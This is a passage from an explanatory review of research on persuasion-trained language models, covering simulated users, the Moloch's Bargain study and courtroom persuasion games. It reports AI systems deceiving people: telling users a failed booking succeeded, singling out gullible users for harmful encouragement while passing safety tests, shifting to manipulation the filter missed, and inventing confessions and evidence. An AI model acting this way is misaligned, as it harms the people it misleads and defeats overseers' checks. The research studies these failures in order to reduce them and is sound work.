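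Newer versions of the open models were often easier to mislead than older ones. On safety questions, Qwen 2 gave up 44 per cent of its correct answers, and Qwen 2.5 gave up 75 per cent. Tan and colleagues suggest more extensive preference training, in which developers reward the answers people like best, as a possible cause, but they did not isolate its effect. They did show that preference training can control how readily a model gives way. After they used it to train Llama 3.1-8B to refute misleading arguments, the model gave up fewer than 1 per cent of its correct answers on safety, down from 94 per cent, but it also rejected almost every valid correction. Sycophancy is therefore a plausible explanation, but these results do not establish that ordinary chatbot training caused the problem.

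### Do simulated users object to the same things as real ones?

Huang (2026) found in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* that most simulated users object more often than real ones, whereas agreeableness alone would make them object less often. Huang took real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Models then wrote the user's next message, and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled whether the user pushed back in each real and simulated message, either by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said or by insisting on their own position.

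Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each. Huang found a pattern when he divided the conversations by whether a model judged the assistant's position correct.

| Assistant's message | Pushback from real users (%) | Pushback from GPT-6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, position correct | 19.3 | 21.1 |
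| Challenge, position incorrect | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsement, position correct | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsement, position incorrect | 12.2 | 58.1 |

People objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas Luna objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole because an outside observer would have to wait forever to see it happen. The assistant partly agreed, and the real user repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, instead explained why the argument fails.

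A persuader always challenges the persuadee's opinion, so only the top two rows are relevant to training. Luna pushed back on correct challenges about as often as people did, and on incorrect ones twice as often. A persuader trained against Luna might learn to avoid errors that Luna can detect, but Luna couldn't check an invented anecdote or an unpublished statistic. Pushback is also only a rough measure of opinion change, since someone can object and then change their mind, or stay silent and remain unconvinced.

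Some of Luna's resistance was hard to classify. After a challenge, 21.2 per cent of its messages claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request, against 5.7 per cent of real users' messages. About half of these claims were disguised insistence. Counting them as pushback would make Luna appear more responsive to disagreement, though still less so than people. The correctness labels are also uncertain because a model assigned them. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 144 of the challenges, Luna's pushback again doubled when the assistant was wrong, from 25 to 50 per cent, but real users' pushback nearly doubled too, from 14 to 27 per cent.

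### Thin personas and excess knowledge

Luna's correction of its own character's argument fits the idea that a model playing a persona still behaves much like an assistant. In a sample of 20 conversations where Luna disputed an endorsement, it corrected a claim made by the user it was playing in ten, while no real user corrected their own claim. Simulated users also never changed the subject, which real users did in 6 to 10 per cent of cases. Huang suspects that the prompt caused this difference. Earlier research that Huang reviews found simulated users more cooperative and wordier than real ones, and less likely to leave. A simulated user can therefore be too willing to continue a conversation and too ready to argue about facts within it, as one would expect of an assistant trained to be helpful and accurate. But none of these studies varied how deeply a model held its persona and measured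 whether it gave way less, so this explanation is a conjecture.

A related explanation is that a model may know far more about a subject than the person it plays, and so respond to arguments as an expert would. Huang partly tested this by telling Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. In 360 conversations, pushback against endorsements of incorrect positions fell from 57 to 41 per cent. Pushback against incorrect challenges barely changed, from 54 to 52 per cent, although it should also have fallen if excess knowledge were the only cause. The instruction also told Luna which signal to respond to, so even the improvement may have come from following the prompt. Huang did not measure what the users or the models knew.

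Examples of real behaviour helped even less. When Huang showed Luna how real users had replied in three similar situations, its overall level of pushback moved closer to that of people, but it remained as insensitive to disagreement as before. Changing the model made more difference. In tests on 200 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement about as strongly as people did, but they objected far too often. Sonnet pushed back after half of all challenges, while the real users in the same conversations did so after about a fifth.

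## What do persuaders learn from simulated customers, voters and readers?

Most of the persuaders described so far argue with one persuadee at a time and earn a reward when its stated opinion changes. Shops, political candidates and influencers usually write one message for many people and count purchases, votes or likes. El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), trained language models for this kind of success, using simulated customers, voters and readers. Training made the models' texts slightly more popular and, in most cases, more misleading or inflammatory, even though the models had instructions to stay faithful to the facts.

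The title goes back to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, according to *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Alexander named competition that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody wants after Moloch, an ancient god said to have demanded child sacrifice.

### Choosing between two messages

El and Zou, of Stanford University, used two persuaders with eight billion parameters each, one Qwen model and one Llama model. Each persuader reads a product description from Amazon, a candidate's biography or a news article, then writes competing versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. GPT-4o mini plays the audience of 20 film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character reads two versions and picks the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. The version chosen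 by the majority wins.

In the simpler training method, the persuader learns to imitate the winning texts. In the other, it also learns to predict the simulated audience's comments on the texts, which may show why a text won and not just that it did. For a sales pitch, the persuader is given the real product description and the competing pitches, and has to predict a shopper's opinion of them.

Neither method measures whether opinions shift. A voter who dislikes both statements still has to choose one, and a shopper can't leave without buying. El and Zou's "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained persuader's pitches won 56.3 per cent of choices against the untrained persuader's, where an even split would be 50 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether better pitches would bring a shop more buyers.

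The table gives the trained persuaders' share of choices against their untrained versions, in per cent.

| Text | Qwen, winning texts | Qwen, winning texts and thoughts | Llama, winning texts | Llama, winning texts and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 50.1 | 50.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Campaign statements | 52.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Social media posts | 55.4 | 57.5 | 52.8 | 52.4 |

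Learning to predict the characters' thoughts helped Qwen a little in all three tasks, but helped Llama only with campaign statements. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini, the model that played the audience. Its sales pitches won 58.1 per cent of choices after training on winning texts, and 56.4 per cent when it also learned to predict the thoughts. OpenAI's training service flagged the campaign version as unsafe and blocked it. The open models could be trained without such a check, and a training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

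### What the winning texts contained

GPT-4o then checked the texts for several problems. A sales pitch counted as misrepresentation if GPT-4o judged that it involved unfair or deceptive business practice. A campaign statement or post counted as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the source. GPT-4o also checked for populist language, such as "take back" or "fight for the people", and for posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem.

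| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winning texts | Qwen, with thoughts | Llama, untrained | Llama, winning texts | Llama, with thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
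| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Disinformation fell only in Llama's posts, by 14.7 per cent with one method and 28.9 per cent with the other, and those posts still became more popular. Every other problem became more common with both persuaders and both methods.

El and Zou report relative changes, which can make similar increases look very different. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, which they report as an increase of 188.6 per cent. The share of its campaign statements containing populism rose from 26.69 to 30.01 per cent after training on winning texts, which they report as 12.5 per cent. Both are increases of about three texts in every hundred.

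In the published examples, the texts become more specific with further training. The untrained persuader's pitch for a watch case doesn't mention the case's material. After training on winning texts, the pitch describes the case as made of "high-quality materials", and after training with thoughts as well, it describes soft, flexible silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. The untrained persuader's post about a bombing in Pakistan gives no casualty figures. One trained version's post correctly reports at least 78 deaths, and the other's reports 80.

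These examples suggest that the audience may reward precise details, whether or not they are true. A persuader that uses more details will make more mistakes, even if each detail is as likely to be correct as before. GPT-4o's labels show which texts contain an unsupported number but not how many correct numbers the persuader used, so they can't separate this effect from a growing willingness to invent things. The labels also don't cover invented claims without numbers, and a true figure the persuader remembered from elsewhere would be labeled disinformation. The silicone claim is unsupported but might be correct.

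### Problems with the headline figures

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs each gain in popularity with an increase in harmful content, but only for social media do the paired figures come from the same training. Those figures are all from Qwen trained with the simulated audience's thoughts.

| Abstract's claim | Where the gain comes from | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, winning texts | Llama, with thoughts |
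| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, with thoughts | Qwen, winning texts |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more harmful encouragement | Qwen, with thoughts | Qwen, with thoughts |

The Llama persuader that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. The one that gained 4.9 points in elections produced 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populism. The mixed pairs therefore overstate some harms and understate another. The abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference repeats all of these pairs unchanged.

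The social media figures are the most solid part of the results on disinformation, although a reader of Language Log mocked their "spurious precision". El and Zou measured each rate three times, and the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation ranged from 1.56 to 1.76 per cent before training and from 4.69 to 4.89 per cent after it.

The complaint fits the sales figure much better. The 14.0 per cent increase is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The three runs before training gave 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent, and the three after it gave 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54. The whole increase comes from the difference between one run before training and one after it, because the other four gave the same result.

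Even the spread between runs probably understates the uncertainty. El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second audience. The persuaders' instructions mention neither audience, so the untrained persuaders should have scored about the same both times. But the untrained Qwen persuader's rate of disinformation in posts was 1.66 per cent with one audience and 2.70 per cent with the other, and the untrained Llama persuader's was 7.78 and 5.86 per cent. Many of the changes that El and Zou attribute to training are smaller than these differences.

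### Does popularity depend on dishonesty?

Most of the persuaders' gain in popularity doesn't seem to come from giving up honesty, although the word "bargain" implies that it does. The additional Qwen posts with unsupported numbers make up 3.1 per cent of the total. Even if each of them won all the votes instead of half, they would add only about 1.6 points to Qwen's share of choices, which actually rose by 7.5 points. In sales, the extra misleading pitches could explain even less of Llama's gain. Most of the improvement must come from changes that GPT-4o didn't label as disinformation or misrepresentation, such as better writing or a tone that the characters liked.

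Training Qwen on winning texts also raised the rate of misrepresentation in its sales pitches from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. This brought no real benefit, as the pitches won only 50.1 per cent of choices.

The results with the second audience are further evidence against a fixed trade-off. GPT-4o mini played people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside, instead of film characters. El and Zou drew these details at random, so the audience was varied but did not match any real population. Average gains were larger than with the film characters in five of six comparisons. With the thoughts included, for example, the two persuaders' sales pitches won an average of 57.4 per cent of choices, compared with 53.2 per cent with the film characters.

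Harmful content increased less consistently. It rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the film characters and in 13 with the demographic profiles. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement in posts fell slightly. Populism showed the most consistent sizeable change in the experiments, rising with both persuaders, both methods and both audiences. For Qwen trained on winning texts, it went from 23.9 to 29.8 per cent with the demographic profiles. But populist language isn't necessarily false, and some of the candidates' biographies are already combative, such as one that includes a promise to "fight mandates and regulation".

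El and Zou plotted gains in popularity against increases in harm and found that the two usually went together, except in Qwen's sales pitches and Llama's posts. In the appendix, they describe the cases in one of these plots as "cherry-picked". The experiments do not test a race to the bottom, because each persuader learned from contests between its own texts and no rival responded by becoming more dishonest.

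*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives some independent support for the broader worry. It reports strategic deception among language-model bargaining agents in simulated markets, and warns that such behaviour could arise wherever developers train agents to maximise financial gain.

### Would people reward the same claims?

The published instructions for the simulated readers mention two posts but no source. A reader who sees a death toll of 80 can't know that the news article said 78, so the persuader isn't penalized for inventing the figure. This does not show that the audience's ignorance caused the dishonesty, or that real people, who can look things up, would have prevented it.

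Disinformation rose in Qwen's posts and fell in Llama's, although neither audience could look anything up, so an audience's inability to check facts can't fully explain the rise. Training on such an audience doesn't discourage invented details, but it encourages them only if the audience favors posts that contain them.

In the social media experiments, between 1.7 and 7.8 per cent of posts contained disinformation before training, depending on the persuader and the set of experiments. After training with thoughts, all four rates were between 4.8 and 5.7 per cent. The audience may have preferred a moderate amount of numerical detail, which would have led Qwen to add numbers and Llama to drop some. With only four rates, the narrower range could also be a coincidence. A better test would be to train one persuader on an audience that can read the original article and another on an audience that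 can't.

Real people often lack this information too. Someone scrolling through posts seldom opens the article behind each one, and a shopper may not learn what a watch case is made of until the watch arrives. The shopper can then return the watch or leave a bad review, but the model has already been rewarded for the purchase. Training on real clicks would have much the same problem unless the reward also counted returns and complaints.

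El and Zou asked people to choose between sales pitches from before and after training, and people somewhat preferred the later ones. This is little evidence of whether people reward false claims. At the rates of misrepresentation that GPT-4o found, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches in the test would have misrepresented the product, so the preference must come almost entirely from other differences.

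*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the use of a few model-played personas to stand in for large human audiences a "significant limitation". Another part of the problem is that GPT-4o mini plays all 20 personas. If it favors precise-sounding figures, personas as different as a bitter Shakespearean actor and a girl from Kansas may both vote for messages that contain them.

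### Learning from users' approval

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in commercial chatbots. In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. During training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to discourage the user from making the trip.

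A real customer would not be able to see the error either. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. So people can reward false claims they cannot check, at least in those tasks.

The other settings relied on weaknesses that only some people have. In one, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, they asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with even extreme views. In the setting closest to persuasion, users were undecided about whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as a cigarette. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

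The training started from a Llama model that behaved well in nearly all these situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, they had written the weaknesses into the simulation by making undecided users always enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, which they call unrealistic. The experiments show that training can find a weakness in an audience, but not how common such weaknesses are among people.

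### Manipulating the susceptible few

A weakness does not have to be common for training to exploit it. In the setting where users want support for harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues divided users into two groups. One group was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The other was independent and did not. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the trained chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information did not explicitly identify a user as gullible.

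The chatbot earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently, because encouragement raises its ratings from one group and lowers them from the other. El and Zou's majority vote discourages such targeting. A pitch that appeals to one character in 20 and puts off the rest will lose, so the persuader has to appeal to most of the audience.

Persuaders that talk to one person at a time have no such restriction. The KDDI persuader re-estimates its listener's personality at every turn, and PROBE-RPO learned to open most conversations by asking about the persuadee's concerns. Both behaviors can help a persuader respond to what someone cares about, but they would also help it find out who is easy to mislead. A persuader could treat 98 people honestly and manipulate the other two, and an average acceptance rate would not show it.

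Standard safety tests also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely differed from the original model's. When only 2 per cent of users had been gullible during training, the scores were the same as the original model's.

### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of it. The added examples did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed the problem was solved.

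Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. This manipulation was harder for the filter to detect, and a real customer might never notice it.

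Where the harm was obvious, as with encouragement to take drugs, the filter removed most of it from the training data. The chatbot still learned to produce harmful answers consistently from only the borderline conversations that the filter let through. A filter for false sales claims could fail similarly. It might remove the pitch that mentions silicone but keep the one that promises "high-quality materials", and the persuader would learn to describe products in vague, flattering terms.

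Reading the model's private reasoning is not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to reason privately before it answered, it almost always used that reasoning to justify harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. The chatbot had not written out its reasoning during training, so training changed that reasoning even though the reward was never based on it.

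## Why does training for belief shift produce fabricated evidence, and what reduces it?

In campaign statements and social media posts, El and Zou counted only inventions that contained a number. A criminal trial with a fixed list of evidence lets researchers catch other kinds too. For example, if a prosecutor describes a confession that isn't on the list, the prosecutor has made it up. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained persuaders in trials like this, with a reward that depended almost entirely on how much they changed a juror's belief.

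### The courtroom game

The cases come from the archive of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Cheng and colleagues turned them into persuasion games for their work on cognitive models. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of these games and tested on another 100. The persuader plays the prosecutor. It receives a summary of the case and a numbered list of evidence, mostly witness statements, and addresses a juror three times. After each speech, the juror replies and gives the probability that the defendant is guilty, from 0 to 1.

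Two Qwen models, with four and eight billion parameters, trained as persuaders, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. A "neutral" juror starts with a belief of 0.5. A "stubborn" one starts at 0.1, with instructions to change its mind reluctantly and to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof. The reward is:

reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score covers only the layout of the persuader's output. The rest of the reward depends only on the outcome, so a persuader that raises the stubborn juror's belief to 0.7 earns 0.6 even if the defendant was innocent.

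The juror never sees the list of evidence. Wei and colleagues warn it that the prosecutor wants a conviction and may hold evidence back, but also say that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true". They tell the persuader that the juror can't see the list, and ask it to be honest. They therefore only request the honest reporting that Kamenica and Gentzkow require, and the juror has no reason to suspect that the persuader might be dishonest.

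### From one invention per game to six

Over 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, the average shift in the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller persuader and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror started each game 10 per cent sure of guilt, so the largest possible shift was 0.9, and the trained persuaders left the juror 96 per cent sure on average. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

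In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor they had invited to supper. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in a back room. The trained persuader opened with this evidence, which raised the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.45. According to the juror's explanation, the case still lacked an eyewitness to the theft or a confession. In its next speech, the persuader invented a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described a surveillance video from the public house, even though the archive ends in 1913, before such video existed.

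The juror's reply had in effect specified what to invent, but the persuader sometimes invents evidence without such a prompt. In a forgery case, the larger persuader invented a forensic document examiner, bank records and a recorded confession, even though the juror was already 92 per cent sure of guilt before the last speech.

Persuaders trained against the neutral juror fabricated evidence less often. The smaller one did so in 73 per cent of games after training with the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training with the stubborn one. A likely reason is that the persuader runs out of real evidence. It has three speeches of about 500 words each to fill and only a short list of evidence to draw on, which is often not enough for a juror who starts at 0.1 and asks for overwhelming proof.

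Training mostly made the persuaders do more of what they already did. The number of different improper strategies per game rose by just over a quarter, while the number of fabrications more than quadrupled.

The fabrication also spread to other settings. Wei and colleagues tested the persuaders, which had trained only on trials, as sellers trying to get a buyer to view a house and as nutritionists advising a patient with low energy. The persuaders fabricated substantially more in both roles than they had before training, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled. The nutrition test is narrow, though, because its 28 games are built from the same five facts.

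### Which tactics go with larger shifts?

To find out which persuasion strategies the reward encourages, Wei and colleagues used a list of 42. They consider 31 acceptable, such as logical appeals, storytelling and expert endorsement, and the other 11 improper, or "misaligned". Some of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence (false information) or twisting real evidence (misrepresentation). Others put pressure on the juror, such as "belief coercion", in which the persuader dictates the conclusion, for example by announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90 per cent.

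The two models produced 8,800 conversations under prompts that encouraged different strategies. The Qwen model that played the juror also labelled the strategies in each conversation. Because some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better speeches, Wei and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of prompt and model. They then measured how strongly each strategy was associated with a higher final belief.

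Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger belief shifts. But several acceptable strategies also did well, including logical appeals and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point), so the persuaders could have earned more reward by arguing better. Wei and colleagues conclude that training favours whichever rewarding behaviour is easiest to find. Fabricating evidence is probably very easy to find, because a made-up written confession would help in almost any case, whereas a good logical argument has to fit the particular evidence.

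These are only associations, and they need particular care because the same model judged the speeches as a juror and labelled them as an auditor. A striking passage may both raise the model's belief and make it more likely to label a strategy there. A cleaner test would insert one invented item into an otherwise unchanged speech and compare the juror's reactions to the two versions.

### Does the persuader know that its claims are false?

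A persuader might invent evidence deliberately, or it might lose track of what was on the list. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each persuader at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the persuader, as it was at each stage, whether the claims were true facts about the case. In one version of the test, the persuader was given only the case and the evidence. In the other, the judge interrupted the trial just before the speech containing the invention and demanded a truthful answer.

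Fabricated claims from late in training were easier to recognise than early ones. But the persuaders became worse at recognising the same claims as training went on, and they made more mistakes during a trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues infer that some fabrication is hallucination rather than deliberate deception.

The test can't fully show that the persuader lost the ability to tell true claims from false ones, because every claim in it was supposed to be false. A persuader that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also appear to have lost that ability, and training a model to argue for the prosecution might well make it more likely to answer that way. Some of the claims may also not be invented. The published example, from a case in which a man was shot after rumours of a ghost, is that no one reported seeing a phantom that night, but under the auditor's instructions,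 statements about missing evidence don't count as false claims.

Teaching the persuaders to recognise fabrications did little to change their behaviour. Wei and colleagues added a second training task in which the persuader had to sort true statements about a case from false ones. The false statements included real evidence with one detail changed, so the persuader couldn't succeed just by noticing that fabrications tend to be shorter. The persuader became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but used about as many improper strategies as persuaders without this training.

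Conversely, persuaders penalized for misconduct behaved better without becoming much better at spotting fabrications. Both results make sense because a persuader that can identify a lie still gets a higher reward for telling it, unless the reward penalizes lying.

### Instructions and clean examples

Some of the remedies Wei and colleagues tried leave the reward unchanged. One is a prompt that defines all 42 strategies and forbids the 11 improper ones. Another is to train the persuader on examples of good conduct before reinforcement learning. The examples came from either the persuader itself or GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. Each argued 200 of the cases, and Wei and colleagues kept 614 conversations from each in which the auditor found nothing improper. The table shows how much these steps reduced the number of improper strategies per game before any reinforcement learning.

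| Remedy | Smaller persuader | Larger persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the persuader's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Once training for belief shift began, the persuaders quickly returned to improper strategies. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than the others after the same amount of training.

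The persuader could remember its instructions and still break them. In one assault trial, a persuader wrote in its private notes that it would make "No false claims or misrepresentation". It then told the juror about a letter, giving it a date and saying it had been checked against estate records. Neither detail was in the evidence. As quoted, the letter warns the defendant to stop, but the persuader presented it as a threat he had made.

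Training on examples can also have unwanted effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares several ways of training agents towards honesty or towards a business's interests. Only fine-tuning on dialogues chosen to favour honesty clearly reduced deception, by 11 percentage points to 40 per cent. In one condition, fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception raised the success rate of the remaining lies from 41 per cent to 76 or 77 per cent, whether the training was meant to promote honesty or the business's interests.

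### A penalty for each improper strategy

The most effective remedy in the courtroom changed the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each of the 11 improper strategies that the auditor found in a game:

reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of improper strategies used

With this penalty, an improper strategy increases the persuader's reward only if it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. A persuader can gain at most 0.9 from the stubborn juror, so three improper strategies would cancel out even a perfect result. The table shows the results over 200 steps of training with the penalty. All the persuaders also had the instructions.

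| Training | Persuader | Improper strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Smaller | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Penalty | Larger | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Smaller | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Penalty after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Larger | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Penalising misconduct during training more than halved it. The persuaders still became more persuasive than they were at the start, but they gained much less than without the penalty. Training on belief shift alone had raised the shift by about 76 per cent for the smaller persuader and 132 per cent for the larger one. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini reduced misconduct and increased persuasiveness, bringing the small persuaders roughly level with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The persuaders' own clean examples offered little advantage once penalty training was under way.

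Pressure on the juror fell much more than distortion of the facts. This may be partly because a persuader can drop a phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" without changing its case, whereas it's harder to say where a strong reading of the evidence becomes a misrepresentation. The penalty's design may also contribute, because it counts each strategy only once per game. A persuader that has invented one witness can invent five more without increasing its penalty. Penalizing every fabricated claim would fix this. The reported reductions also count strategies, not individual fabrications, so we can't tell from them how many inventions remained in each game.

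A penalty may also fail to reduce fabrication if it doesn't affect the process that produces it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language-model merchants whose reputation suffered when they fabricated claims kept fabricating about as often as before. They became more honest only when the penalty also triggered a written reflection on it. Without memory of earlier rounds, they started fabricating again whenever their reputation recovered.

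### How reliable is the audit?

The Qwen model that plays the juror also judges which improper strategies a persuader has used. In penalty training, the penalty is based on these judgments, and so is the measure of whether it worked. A persuader could therefore improve its score by disguising its misconduct. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly shifted to a kind of manipulation that was harder to detect with their filter.

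Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.81), but they saw the auditor's verdict before giving their own, which tends to increase agreement. Two of the four persuaders in the sample had trained with the penalty for 100 steps, so the review offers some reassurance that the persuaders had not learned to hide their misconduct by then. None of the 30 games came from the persuaders trained on belief shift alone, where fabrications rose from one to six. That rise is probably real, because the published fabrications are blatant, but its exact size is less certain.

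The remedies' relative effects were similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, played the stubborn juror, so the results don't depend on a single juror. A persuader with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller ones.

### Would these tactics work on people?

All the jurors in these experiments were simulated, and the simulated juror has weaknesses that a person might not share. For example, in one game a persuader trained with the penalty argued the case of the stolen clothes again, this time without the invented note or video. Its first speech raised the juror's belief to 0.35. Its second speech repeated the same evidence with more emphasis and raised it to 0.82.

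A rational juror's belief would hardly have changed. The belief in guilt rose from odds of about 0.54 to about 4.6. To justify that change, the second speech would have needed new evidence more than eight times as likely to exist if the men were guilty as if they were innocent, but it contained no new evidence. The speeches also left out the testimony of Ackerman's wife, who said she had carried the bag into the front room herself. Leaving out evidence isn't one of the 11 improper strategies, so the persuader received no penalty for it.

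The average belief after ordinary training is also suspicious. A rational juror's beliefs should average out to the true share of guilty defendants, as the judge's did in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, but this juror started at 0.1 and ended at an average of 0.96. Wei and colleagues assigned the starting belief without estimating it from the archive, so the true share may be well above 0.1, but a rational juror would average 0.96 only if nearly all the defendants were guilty.

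Simulated jurors can resemble people in other ways. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested them on controversial modern cases and found several patterns known from legal psychology. For example, first impressions are hard to shift, and defendants' statements can help or hurt their case. The stubborn juror, however, was easily moved from its first impression despite its instructions.

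Human jurors also hear from the defence, which would ask to see the video. The most blatant inventions therefore exploit a feature of this game, that nobody contradicts the prosecutor. Announcing that guilt is now 98 per cent certain probably exploits the game too, since the juror must next write down a number between 0 and 1. Such pressure might irritate people, but none of these experiments tested it on them.

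People often can't check invented evidence in the middle of a conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When GPT-4o had permission to lie and argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and about 23 per cent of the model's checkable claims were false. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by a similar amount, 12.9 points.

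Even so, false claims may not persuade people better than true ones. In a later experiment by Costello and colleagues, three newer models agreed to promote conspiracies. Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims (41 per cent) and raised belief the most, by 23.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro made the most (89 per cent) and raised it the least, by 16.1. The models differ in many other ways, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result with people in Britain in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Models persuaded more when they made more factual claims, and for a given total, the number of false ones made no clear difference. Telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive either, but this is a weak test because the instruction increased its inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

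So people seem to respond to a steady supply of specific, relevant claims. On a political issue, a well-informed model can keep finding real ones. In the courtroom, the prosecutor has only a short list, so it probably has an unusually strong reason to invent more, and its audience is unusually trusting.

Costello and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its share of false claims to about 6 per cent and the rise in conspiracy beliefs from 11.9 points to 4.6. In 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not argue for the conspiracy at all. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective. Unlike the persuaders in the courtroom, GPT-4o was not then trained with rewards for changing minds.

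The remaining 4.6 points are harder to remove. The model could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a tactic Costello and colleagues call paltering. An auditor that checks each statement against the evidence won't catch this, because each statement is accurate.

### Penalising false beliefs

A developer can catch this kind of deception by looking at what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, created the house-selling and nutrition games that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. In the first of these, the seller knows five facts about a house, such as whether it has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. The measure, which they call *belief misalignment*, compares the buyer's beliefs about these facts with the truth:

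belief misalignment = (number of false beliefs at the end − number at the start) / number of messages from the seller

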